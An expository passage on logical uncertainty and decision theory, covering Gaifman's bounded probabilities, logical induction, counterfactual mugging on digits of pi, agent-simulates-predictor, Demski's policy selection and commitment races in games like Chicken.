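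Gaifman returned to the subject four decades after the work on general claims, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), which defines probabilities over a limited set of sentences. The agent has to respect only the logical relations it can prove using sentences in the set. For instance, the set might contain the ten possible claims about a digit of pi and the statement that exactly one of them is true, but not the steps of a calculation that would identify the digit. Giving each claim a probability of 1/10 is then coherent. As the agent thinks further, it adds sentences to the set, and eventually it has to move each probability to 0 or 1. This describes how an agent can be consistent within the limits of what it has considered, but the agent still has to choose the set and the probabilities.

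In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate a proposal they published in 2012. They take up Savage's challenge, which they read as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. One existing strategy is to drop the requirement that an agent's probabilities cover all logical combinations of the statements it considers. Another uses Good's imaginary "statistician's stooge", an assistant who withholds some information from the statistician. For example, the assistant could hide the fact that a quantity is a digit of pi and say only that it is a whole number from 0 to 9. Ordinary probability theory then applies, but the statistician has to ignore something they know.

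Seidenfeld and colleagues instead let the agent be incoherent and measure by how much. Their rate of incoherence is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. The agent that paid $1.10 for tickets worth $1 lost about 9% of its stake. If it reconsiders and lowers its probability for an even digit from 0.6 to 0.52, the two tickets cost $1.02 and the guaranteed loss falls to about 2%. An agent can therefore become less incoherent by thinking, even if it never becomes fully coherent.

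Bayesian learning can help to reduce incoherence, as tests for prime numbers show. Near 10^1000, about one whole number in 2,300 is prime. Michael Rabin's test, published in 1980, checks a number in rounds, using a new random choice each time. A prime passes every round, and a composite number passes any one round with probability at most 1/4. If a number passes ten rounds, the odds that it is composite fall from about 2,300 to 1 to at most 2,300 / 4^10, or roughly 0.002 to 1. The agent should then be at least 99.7% sure that the number is prime. Its original probability of 1/2,300 was incoherent, because arithmetic already determines whether the number is prime, but conditioning on the results brings it close to the truth.

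One critic, who otherwise found the proposal promising, objected that it leaves out the reasoning algorithm. Bayesian learning requires likelihoods, the probabilities of a result under each hypothesis. In the example, Rabin had already supplied these by proving how often composite numbers pass the test. Random sampling can supply likelihoods for some other mathematical questions, such as the value of a constant. But people usually learn more by relating a question to other things they know or suspect, even if some of those beliefs conflict. The proposal has no procedure for doing this, and the only detailed one the critic knew of was logical induction.

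### Judging a method by many answers

A probability of 1/10 that a particular digit of pi is, say, 7 is a poor answer when judged on that digit alone, because either 0 or 1 would be exactly right, and some very short program prints the right answer without calculating anything. MacFie concludes that computational uncertainty makes sense only for a whole class of questions, and that one should compare general methods of answering them in a limited time.

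A scoring rule makes the comparison exact. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. Let the questions be whether each of a long run of digits is a 7, and assume that one digit in ten is. Always answering 1/10 gives an average score of

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09.

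Always answering 0 scores 0.1, and always answering 1/2 scores 0.25. Calculating every digit would score 0, but if the digits are too far out to calculate and have no pattern a fast program could find, 1/10 is the best available answer.

MacFie uses the average score because the worst case is uninformative. An agent that cannot solve a problem exactly would get its best worst-case score by always answering 1/2. But an average depends on which questions one includes and how often each comes up. MacFie acknowledges that people can place the same question in different classes and so reach different probabilities. The approach also covers only questions that a computation can settle, since a bet on an undecidable sentence might never pay out.

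### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction so that a program can calculate the probabilities and no bookmaker with limited computing power can exploit them indefinitely. Other desirable properties, such as long-run consistency, follow from these two requirements.

Each sentence of a formal language becomes an asset. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the agent's probability for the sentence. Prices can change every day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The agent aims to set sensible prices well before the proofs arrive.

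The bookmakers are programs called traders. On day n, a trader decides how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to do this grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under every assignment of truth values that agrees with everything published so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

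Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is the $4.50 it had spent. From then on, every share is worth $1. After 100 days, the trader has made $50, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, these shares are worth at least $10 under every open assignment. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever. Prices therefore have to reflect the relations between sentences, including those PA leaves undecided.

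This solves the problem with the digit of pi. A trader whose program already contains the 87,653rd digit can make money for a while, but this does not violate the criterion as long as the market corrects the price in time to keep the trader's total winnings finite.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, but a single program can set prices that none of them can exploit. It works as follows.

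1. The program lists the efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any orders that could lose more than this.
3. It merges the traders into one. The kth trader on the list, with a budget of b dollars, has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the merged trader can never lose more than that.
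4. Each day, it searches for prices at which the merged trader would gain almost nothing, whichever open assignment is correct. The gain it allows shrinks so quickly from day to day that the total stays finite.

If one trader could exploit these prices, the merged trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's profits and lose at most $2 on everything else. Step 4 prevents the merged trader from exploiting the prices, so no single trader can exploit them either.

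The last step works only if suitable prices exist. The sentence "This sentence costs less than 50 cents today" is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A trader that buys a share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously, so that a tiny change in price changes their orders only slightly. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between, and the program can choose that price.

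### Distant digits of pi

*Logical Induction* uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In the function's common two-argument form, Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, but Ack(4,4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of pi at position Ack(n,n) is a 7". φ_n is quick to write down, but for large n there is no known way to calculate the digit before day n.

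Suppose the market prices each new φ_n at 20 cents on day n, and one in ten of these digits is a 7. A trader can sell one share, wait until the background process settles the digit, and then sell a share of the latest sentence. After 1,000 sales, it would have received $200 and paid out about $100. Its profits would grow without limit, although it would have only one unsettled share at a time. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price of φ_n on day n therefore has to approach 10 cents.

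The general theorem requires the sentences to be pseudorandom. This means that every efficient rule for picking out infinitely many of them, even a rule that makes use of the market's prices, selects true sentences with the same long-run frequency, p. If P_n(φ_n) is the price of the nth sentence on day n, then

P_n(φ_n) → p as n grows.

For the digits of pi, p is 1/10, assuming no efficient rule can predict them. The limit describes a series of new sentences, each assigned a probability on its own day. The probability of any single sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1 as the days pass, because the background process will at some point determine the digit.

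The prices of the ten possible claims about each digit must also add up to nearly $1. If they kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the digit became known, and keep 10 cents. An agent that assigned probability 0.6 to a digit being even and 0.5 to it being odd would lose money in the same way. The criterion rules out persistent mistakes of this kind but allows a probability of 1/10 for each possible value of a digit that nobody has calculated.

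Even good probabilities can differ greatly from the proportion of sentences that turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first sentence states that one distant digit is even, the next ten all state this about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, and so on. If the digits can't be predicted, each sentence should get a probability of 50%. But after the block of 1,000, the latest digit accounts for about 90% of all the sentences so far. If it is even, the great majority of the sentences are true, and if the following digit is odd, most are false by the end of the next block. A stronger version of the theorem covers such sequences by considering only selection rules that leave enough time between choices for earlier digits to be settled.

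### Consistency and foresight

Two further theorems matter for an agent that has to predict other programs. The first is that the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ), and that these limits are coherent. Theorems have a limit of 1 and refutable sentences a limit of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits.

The price has to settle. If it were, say, below 40 cents on infinitely many days and above 60 on infinitely many others, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, making at least 20 cents each time. Conditioning a computable prior on proofs does not rule out such endless swings. The theorem doesn't conflict with the argument about program D, because a program can calculate only the daily prices, not the limits they approach.

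The second theorem, called provability induction, concerns how soon the prices become accurate. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down in order, however long their proofs are. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

A slow program might return 0, 1 or 2 for every input even though PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input n, running the program yields a PA proof, but this might take a billion days. For large enough n, the market still assigns a probability close to 1 to "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n. If the price of this claim on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents, and repeat.

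Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy judging Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust new ones before anyone had checked them. An updateless agent needs to make a similar judgment when part of a predictor always returns the same output as the agent's own program S, but is written in a form the agent does not recognize. If Peano arithmetic can prove for each input that the two outputs match, and an efficient program can list these claims, a logical inductor will eventually expect a match without running either program.

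### What the criterion does not guarantee

A logical inductor cannot fully reproduce Gödel's reasoning in the example about zeros in pi. If PA cannot prove a general claim, the claim's limiting price stays below $1, even if PA proves every instance of it. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues satisfies the other conditions in Sawin and Demski's result, so it cannot also satisfy Gaifman's requirement. Giving up that requirement seems reasonable for an agent that mostly needs to predict particular computations.

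The algorithm's use of computing power is a more practical problem. It finds patterns by running through every efficient trader, including vast numbers that do nothing useful, and it has to search for prices that fit all their orders together. Garrabrant and colleagues never intended it for practical use. They suggested testing a much smaller version with a limited set of fast traders and an approximate method of finding prices.

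A logical inductor also cannot focus on a particular question. If an agent's choice depends on one digit of pi, the agent would like to spend its time on that digit or on facts that bear on it, but the inductor works through its traders in the same order whatever the agent needs to know. It does not weigh the time and effort a calculation takes against the amount at stake, so Savage's question about how to account for the effort of thinking remains open. It also does not choose actions, so an agent has to combine its probabilities with a decision rule, which is how the problem of the $5 and $10 bills arose. A later theory, bounded inductive rationality, applies a similar test to choices instead of probabilities.

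Even for an agent with a decision rule, the criterion does not guarantee sensible logical counterfactuals. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician in 1993 could sensibly have said that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem, any claim about what would follow from its being false was logically valid. A logical inductor's prices might give sensible answers until a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

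All these theorems describe what happens eventually, but not when. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute the time in general. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a price of 1 − ε or less after the named day, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem. The second search would eventually succeed for any sentence that is not a theorem, because the limiting price of such a sentence is below 1. One of the searches would therefore always give an answer, which is impossible because no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of arithmetic.

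The criterion also allows the prices on any particular day to be arbitrary. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if someone set every price on day 23 to zero, or replaced the prices for the first million days with random numbers, because a trader can make only a finite profit from those days. An agent that keeps learning can wait for better prices, but an updateless agent that took its prior from an early day would go on judging its policies by prices that the criterion does not constrain.

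## Should an agent act on its earlier ignorance of mathematics?

An updateless agent can use an early day's prices when counterfactual mugging is played with a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Nesov described this game in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), six months after the original. Omega chooses a digit of pi that is too distant for the agent to calculate. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $100, but only to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. By the time Omega announces that the digit is even and asks for the money, the agent has enough computing power to confirm this. Paying at this point requires logical updatelessness, which means acting on earlier ignorance of mathematics as well as of the world.

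### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

The precommitment argument for paying also applies when a digit of pi replaces the coin. Slepnev sets it out in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), crediting the underlying problem to Dai. An AI system that cannot calculate the digit has to write a successor with enough computing power to do so. The successor will play the game, and the original system will get the winnings. Only whether the successor pays when asked matters, so the original system is in effect choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. A system that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 values this bet at $45, just as with the coin, so it writes a successor that pays. Any agent willing to bet on digits of pi at ordinary odds will do the same. If an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, it should also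 pay when it plays the game itself.

But the successor has a proof that the digit is even. To a powerful enough program, this may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Unlike the coin, which could have landed tails, the digit could never have been odd. Slepnev finds the conclusion startling because the agent would have to keep a fixed "logical prior" forever and honor bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

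One commenter on Slepnev's post argued that this difference matters to UDT. A UDT agent uses observations to locate itself within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but it learns about the collection itself through calculation. In Dai's formulation, an agent that hears "heads" still cares about the program in which the coin lands tails. But once it knows that the digit is even, its list of programs contains none in which it receives the $100. The commenter concluded that the agent should probably not pay.

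Another commenter saw no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose a safe contains a record of some physical fact, and the safe's combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, it is ignorant of the fact and the combination in much the same way. This comparison supports the precommitment argument, which uses only the agent's beliefs before it calculates the digit, but it doesn't explain why those beliefs should still count after the calculation.

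### How Omega judges a false digit

When the digit is odd, Omega also has to work out what the agent would do in a logically impossible case, where the digit is even. Nesov proposes that Omega edit the agent's program. Suppose the program calculates the digit in a subroutine and pays if the result is even. The program would refuse to pay if Omega ran it unchanged, because the digit is odd. Omega instead replaces the subroutine's result with "even" and runs the rest. The edited program pays, so the agent receives $100.

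This method requires Omega to find where the agent's program stores its knowledge of the digit. A commenter asked how Omega would edit an agent to treat 0 as odd, and argued that such questions have no objective answer, so the result would depend on details of Omega's code. The commenter added that an agent that knew this code would rewrite itself to get the reward, so any agent, however designed, would have reasons to change itself. Nesov agreed that a fact like the parity of 0 is much harder to isolate than a distant digit, but saw this as a difference of degree.

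Slepnev came to favor a rule based on proofs. Omega would compare the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. This gives a sensible answer only if facts about the agent are easier to prove than the parity of the digit. Otherwise, Omega may find a short proof that the digit is odd, and both statements follow from that.

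Omega can avoid these difficulties by making its forecast before anyone can calculate the digit. It estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit is even. Later, when everyone can calculate the digit, Omega pays $100 with that probability if the digit is odd, and asks for $10 if it is even. Omega never has to simulate an impossible world, because neither parity had been ruled out when it made the forecast. If Omega forecasts well, a policy of paying is still worth $45 under the agent's early beliefs, so the puzzle does not depend on Omega's ability to edit programs.

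Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega picks its questions. If Omega looks for an even digit before it makes the offer, a policy of paying loses $10 every time. In a discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski suggested that an agent might even pay when Omega's offer rests on an obvious contradiction. This could make sense if Omega used a fair process, equally likely to select a true statement, and the agent chose one policy for all such offers.

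### When the agent can calculate the prediction

Mathematical knowledge can also cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. In "agent simulates predictor", a version that LaVictoire quotes from Gary Drescher, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's program and find out whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can follow this argument. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a much simpler program that always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

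The agent can calculate the prediction without harm as long as its choice does not depend on the result. If the predictor can tell that the agent will take one box whatever the calculation shows, the predictor fills the box, and the agent gains $999,000 by not using what it knows.

LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two formal versions. They use PA and the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, which can prove that whatever PA proves is true. In both versions, the agent searches for proofs as modal UDT does, working down from the best payoff, $1,001,000.

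In one version, the predictor searches all PA proofs and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large maximum length. It is a theorem of ZFC that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, so the agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any action yields more, so the agent takes one box. The predictor can verify the agent's finished run step by step in PA, so it finds the proof it needs and fills the box.

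In the other version, LaVictoire swaps the proof systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of limited length, and the agent searches all PA proofs, so it can follow the predictor's run from start to finish. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that either action yields more, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

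A commenter noted that the losing agent's axioms do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. It is still worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and does not prove that it would yield $1,000,000. The agent treats the prediction as a fixed fact, as a CDT agent would, because it finished the predictor's calculation before its own.

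*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes this problem from counterfactual mugging. In the first, an agent that ignores its knowledge of the prediction ends up richer in the situation it is in, which Demski calls "all-upside" updatelessness. In the second, an agent that pays Omega on an even digit gives up $10 to benefit a possible self that it no longer believes in, and whether this was a good deal depends on the prior. Demski calls this "mixed-upside". A commenter objected that both cases trade off one possible self against another, because an agent that takes one box prevents the situation with the empty box from arising. Demski accepted the point, but replied that preventing that situation is a definite improvement, while paying Omega is a gamble. One can therefore accept the case for ignoring the prediction and still reject the case for paying, as Demski notes some decision theories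 do.

### A logical inductor has no prior to go back to

To be logically updateless, an agent needs an earlier state of belief from which to choose its policy. Garrabrant argues in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that logical induction does not supply one. In Garrabrant's example, a predictor knows much more than the agent, but only the agent knows the value of one bit, b. The agent takes either a $5 or a $10 bill. It also gets a large reward if b is 1 and the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 bill had b been 0.

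Suppose the reward is $100 and the predictor gives each value of b a probability of 1/2. An agent that always takes the ten gets $10. An agent that takes the ten when b is 1 and the five when b is 0 gets an average of

0.5 × ($10 + $100) + 0.5 × $5 = $57.50.

An agent that uses its logical inductor's latest prices never learns to do this. When b is 1, its choice cannot affect what it would have done if b were 0. When b is 0, there is no reward to win, so it takes the ten. Before it knew b, it would have wanted to commit to taking the five if b turned out to be 0. Garrabrant thinks problems like this arise all the time. People who don't know a secret may refuse to answer questions about it, even though refusing can hurt them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players also have to consider how they would have played the hands they don't hold.

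A Bayesian agent can solve the problem with UDT because its prior covers both values of b and all its later beliefs come from conditioning that prior on what it learns. It can therefore choose a response to each possibility in advance. A logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 come from 990 more days of trading after day 10, not from conditioning the day 10 prices, and those early prices may not sensibly predict what the later ones will reveal. The early agent is also far less capable than the later one. It can write down a response to each outcome of a coin flip, but for mathematics it has to hand control to a program whose reasoning it cannot follow in advance.

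Garrabrant tried to use universal inductors to supply the prior that UDT needs. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of PA makes it behave like a logical inductor that was given them, so its probabilities before conditioning look like a suitable prior. The agent would use these probabilities to choose a policy that assigns an action to every set of facts a separate theorem prover might report, then take the action assigned to the facts actually reported.

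The attempt failed because the prior already favors the true digits of pi. Universal inductors give simple sequences higher probability, and a short program can print the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the change occurs. If this takes 30 extra bits, the prior makes the altered sequence about a billion times less probable. An inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough early digits is therefore nearly certain of the distant ones, even if it has not been told that it is reasoning about arithmetic. It is uncertain about which axioms hold in its world, but counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi requires uncertainty about what a computation returns.

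If the digit is even, this agent refuses to pay, because paying looks like a certain loss of $10. If the digit is odd, the agent adopts a policy of paying on "even", because it is almost sure that it will never have to. If Omega tests the agent by telling it that the digit is even, the agent collects $100 for an odd digit and loses nothing for an even one. Its average of $50 is higher than the $45 expected by an agent that always pays. But if Omega also alters the agent's beliefs to fit an even digit, the agent refuses in the test and never gets anything.

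### Choosing a policy early

Demski proposed a more direct approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent treats the early prices of a logical inductor as its prior and the later prices as an observation. It follows four steps.

1. Run a logical inductor for a short time, f(n).
2. Use its prices to estimate the expected utility of each available policy, and select the best. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action.
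3. Run the inductor for the full time, n.
4. Give the later prices to the selected policy and take the action that it returns.

For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that runs its inductor for about a million days selects its policy on day 20. The short run must grow with n so that the early prices eventually become reasonable. The method also includes some exploration, which lets the agent learn what its policies lead to.

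The agent does not have to throw away what it learns later, because a policy can use a calculation for one decision and ignore it for another. If the agent is offered an ordinary even-money bet on the digit, the best policy is to look at the later prices and bet on the right parity. If Omega asks for $10, the best policy is to pay regardless of the later prices, because the digit is still unknown on day 20 and paying is worth $45 by the early prices.

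An agent using policy selection also takes one box in "agent simulates predictor", provided the short run is short enough for the predictor to reproduce. The predictor can then see which policy the agent has selected, so the agent does best with a policy of taking one box. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration corrects any false belief about the ten. Demski also describes a case where someone creates an agent to plant flowers, but runs it only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but would rather plant them than not exist. It selects a policy of planting if it does not yet know that it exists when it makes the selection. It may not do so if its starting axioms already let it infer that it exists.

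Demski's list also includes a blackmail problem for which Soares and Fallenstein gave dollar figures. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying is good news, since it means there is no scandal, and pays. But on average, a policy of paying costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The early prices show that the policy has no effect on the chance of a scandal, so an agent using policy selection refuses.

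The Troll Bridge problem remains unsolved. Demski gives a proof sketch, mainly due to Eisenstat, that the agent eventually finds the Löbian argument against crossing, no matter how slowly the short run grows. One commenter doubted the proof, and Demski agreed that it needed checking.

### How long the short run should be

The method works only if the agent selects its policy at the right time. If it selects too early, the prices are still chaotic and it may choose a terrible policy. If it selects too late, it already knows the fact it needed to ignore. Making the short run grow more slowly lets the agent pay for digits that are easier to calculate, but it takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take sillier possibilities seriously.

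An agent has no natural point at which to stop calculating and choose its policy. Demski asks how many heuristics about primality an agent should use before it judges a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega picks a random number near 10^1000, asks for $10 if it is prime, and pays $100 if it is composite and the agent would have paid had it been prime. Paying is the better policy if the odds that the number is composite are greater than 1 to 10. They start at about 2,300 to 1, and each round of Rabin's test that the number passes divides them by at least four. If each round divides them by exactly four, the odds after seven rounds are about 0.14 to 1, and the agent should adopt a policy of paying. After eight rounds they are about 0.035 to 1, and it should refuse. Nothing about the problem determines whether the agent should choose its policy after seven rounds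 or eight.

A commenter suggested adding more stages, in which a very early run of the inductor would determine how a slightly later run chooses the policy, and so on. This helps in some cases but, as noted in a later comment, it gives more power to the earliest and silliest beliefs, so the trade-off remains. According to the same comment, the problem is unsolvable in general because the agent must learn enough but not too much, and to know which information to learn and which to avoid, it would already have to have thought about all of it. It may still be possible to find a stopping time that works well for the beliefs people have and the problems they face in practice.

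The agent may also be unable to tell how hard a digit is to calculate. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* modelled an agent that uses short proofs and an Omega that uses medium-length proofs, with a digit whose parity has only long proofs. The agent pays without understanding the game. It can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, and such a proof would lead Omega to reward every agent, so the agent never works out what would happen if it refused. Demski replied that a logical inductor could guess from experience that a digit is hard to calculate.

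Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. The early inductor picks a program without understanding why it is good, and the result depends mostly on the choice of f. The agent also can't change the policy once it is selected. The policy might be clever enough to consider what other policies would do and imitate them, but the method does not ensure this. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still have no reason to replace itself.

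The proposal suggests a different view of counterfactuals. An agent cannot step outside its problem and replace itself with another agent, but it can do something similar by reasoning from an earlier state of knowledge, in which it did not yet know what it would do. There are many such states, and none gives the one correct account of what each action would lead to. Still, conditional probabilities from an early enough state can be good enough for the agent to use.

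### Averaging over many digits

Earlier in 2017, Demski had tried to do without early beliefs in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. The proposal assumes access to a trustworthy logical counterfactual, which gives the utility an agent would have received under a different strategy. This assumes away the five-and-ten problem, but does not by itself justify paying Omega. Under a correct counterfactual, paying on an even digit costs $10 and gains nothing, since paying does not make the digit odd.

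Demski therefore repeats the game with successive digits of pi. Over 1,000 digits, about half of them even, always paying loses about $5,000 and gains about $50,000, a net average of about $45 per game. For each strategy on a finite list, the agent uses the logical counterfactual to calculate the average utility it would have earned so far. The agent switches strategies only if another's average is higher by more than a small margin, ε. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on the list, as long as each strategy's average settles down and the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear.

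The agent doesn't need a stopping time, but someone has to choose the sequence. If the sequence contains only the even digits, paying loses $10 in every game and the agent refuses, even though the game it faces is the same. The sequence plays much the same role as UDT's prior, since it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. Demski's rule of thumb is to prefer a broader sequence, but no known sequence covers everything. The agent also ignores any early decision whose consequences last forever. Demski still thought this kind of long-run guarantee might be about the most one can hope for from a decision theory for agents with computational uncertainty.

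### Using every completed calculation

A simpler answer is to be updateless about observations but always use the results of completed computations. A commenter proposed this in reply to Martín Soto in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that follows this rule pays Omega after a coin lands heads but refuses after it has calculated that a digit is even. It never has to pretend that a theorem might be false, and nobody has to decide how much mathematics it should ignore. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is at least as powerful as the agent, because it can't calculate the prediction before it chooses. The commenter thought that this rule covers the cases that matter in practice, and that counterfactual muggings that depend on mathematical facts are probably rare.

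The commenter accepted that the rule gives up some value. Before the agent can calculate the digit, it would like to bind itself to pay, so the rule doesn't tile. An agent that follows the rule also loses $999,000 in "agent simulates predictor". The commenter suggested that the agent could make up for such losses by committing in advance, for example by building another agent that pays. Soto answered that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be bad.

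The commenter's main argument for the rule was that it never discourages clear thinking. This is true for an agent that has already received Omega's request, but not for one that expects the game in advance. If that agent expects to refuse after calculating the digit, it would rather not calculate it, much as an EDT agent would pay to keep the contents of Newcomb's box hidden.

Soto also objects that computational and empirical information cannot be cleanly separated. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp boundary between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that depend on how the world is, because people test their beliefs against experience as a connected whole. Soto grants that this may not matter in practice. Another commenter replied that the two kinds of uncertainty differ because unlimited computing power would determine any digit of pi but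 not the result of a coin toss.

In reply, the first commenter defined the boundary by where the information comes from. The agent has a prior over universes and does not revise it after observations, but it uses anything it calculates internally. This is precise enough to program, but it makes the agent's choice depend on where the calculation takes place. Suppose the agent learns from a calculator's screen that the digit is even. That is an observation, so the agent pays the $10, whereas it would have kept the money if it had run the same calculation in its own memory.

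## Why can thinking longer put an agent at a disadvantage against others?

An opponent's choice, unlike a digit of pi, may depend on what the agent plans to do once it knows that choice, so the opponent can exploit an agent that acts on everything it learns. The usual example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives these payoffs, with the agent's payoff first.

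| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

### Committing before the other driver

An agent that waits for the other driver's move and then makes the best reply never crashes. It swerves if the other goes straight, because swerving gives it 2 and crashing gives it 1, and it goes straight if the other swerves. But an opponent who knows this will go straight and get 4, leaving the agent with 2. The opponent can make its plan convincing by throwing its steering wheel out of the window. If the agent throws out its own wheel first, it gets the 4 instead.

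If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash, and this can happen even if both maximize expected payoff. Suppose each thinks the other will commit with probability q and otherwise wait, and that if both wait, both will swerve. Committing is then worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q, and waiting is worth q × 2 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − q, so committing is better if q is below 1/2. Two drivers who put q at 30% both commit, expecting 3.1, and get 1. If crashing were worth −100 instead, committing would be better only if q were below about 1%, so these drivers would both wait.

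Kokotajlo (2019) named such contests "commitment races" in *The Commitment Races problem*. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others will do. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have different ideas of what counts as bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get.

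Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one of them has no use for more than $5. Nash's solution gives each $5, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives that agent $3.33 and the other $6.67. If each has committed to the standard that favors it, their demands add up to $11.67. Even agents with the same standard can make incompatible demands if it takes time to verify a commitment. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same.

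Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not foresee this problem, because the incentive to commit early applies before the agent has thought enough to see it. Soto adds in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that greater intelligence may not help, because the opponents may be more intelligent too. Improving a Go program, for example, makes it better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself.

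### Thinking as a way of learning the other's move

In a commitment race, an agent can be at a disadvantage if it works out the other's choice before settling its own, even if neither has acted yet. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two agents, A and B, who each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the total is at most $10, each gets the amount it named; otherwise both get nothing. B can predict A perfectly, and A knows this. If A names 9, B's best reply is 1. B's skill at prediction therefore lets A dictate the split, much as an agent's computing power puts it at a disadvantage in "agent simulates predictor".

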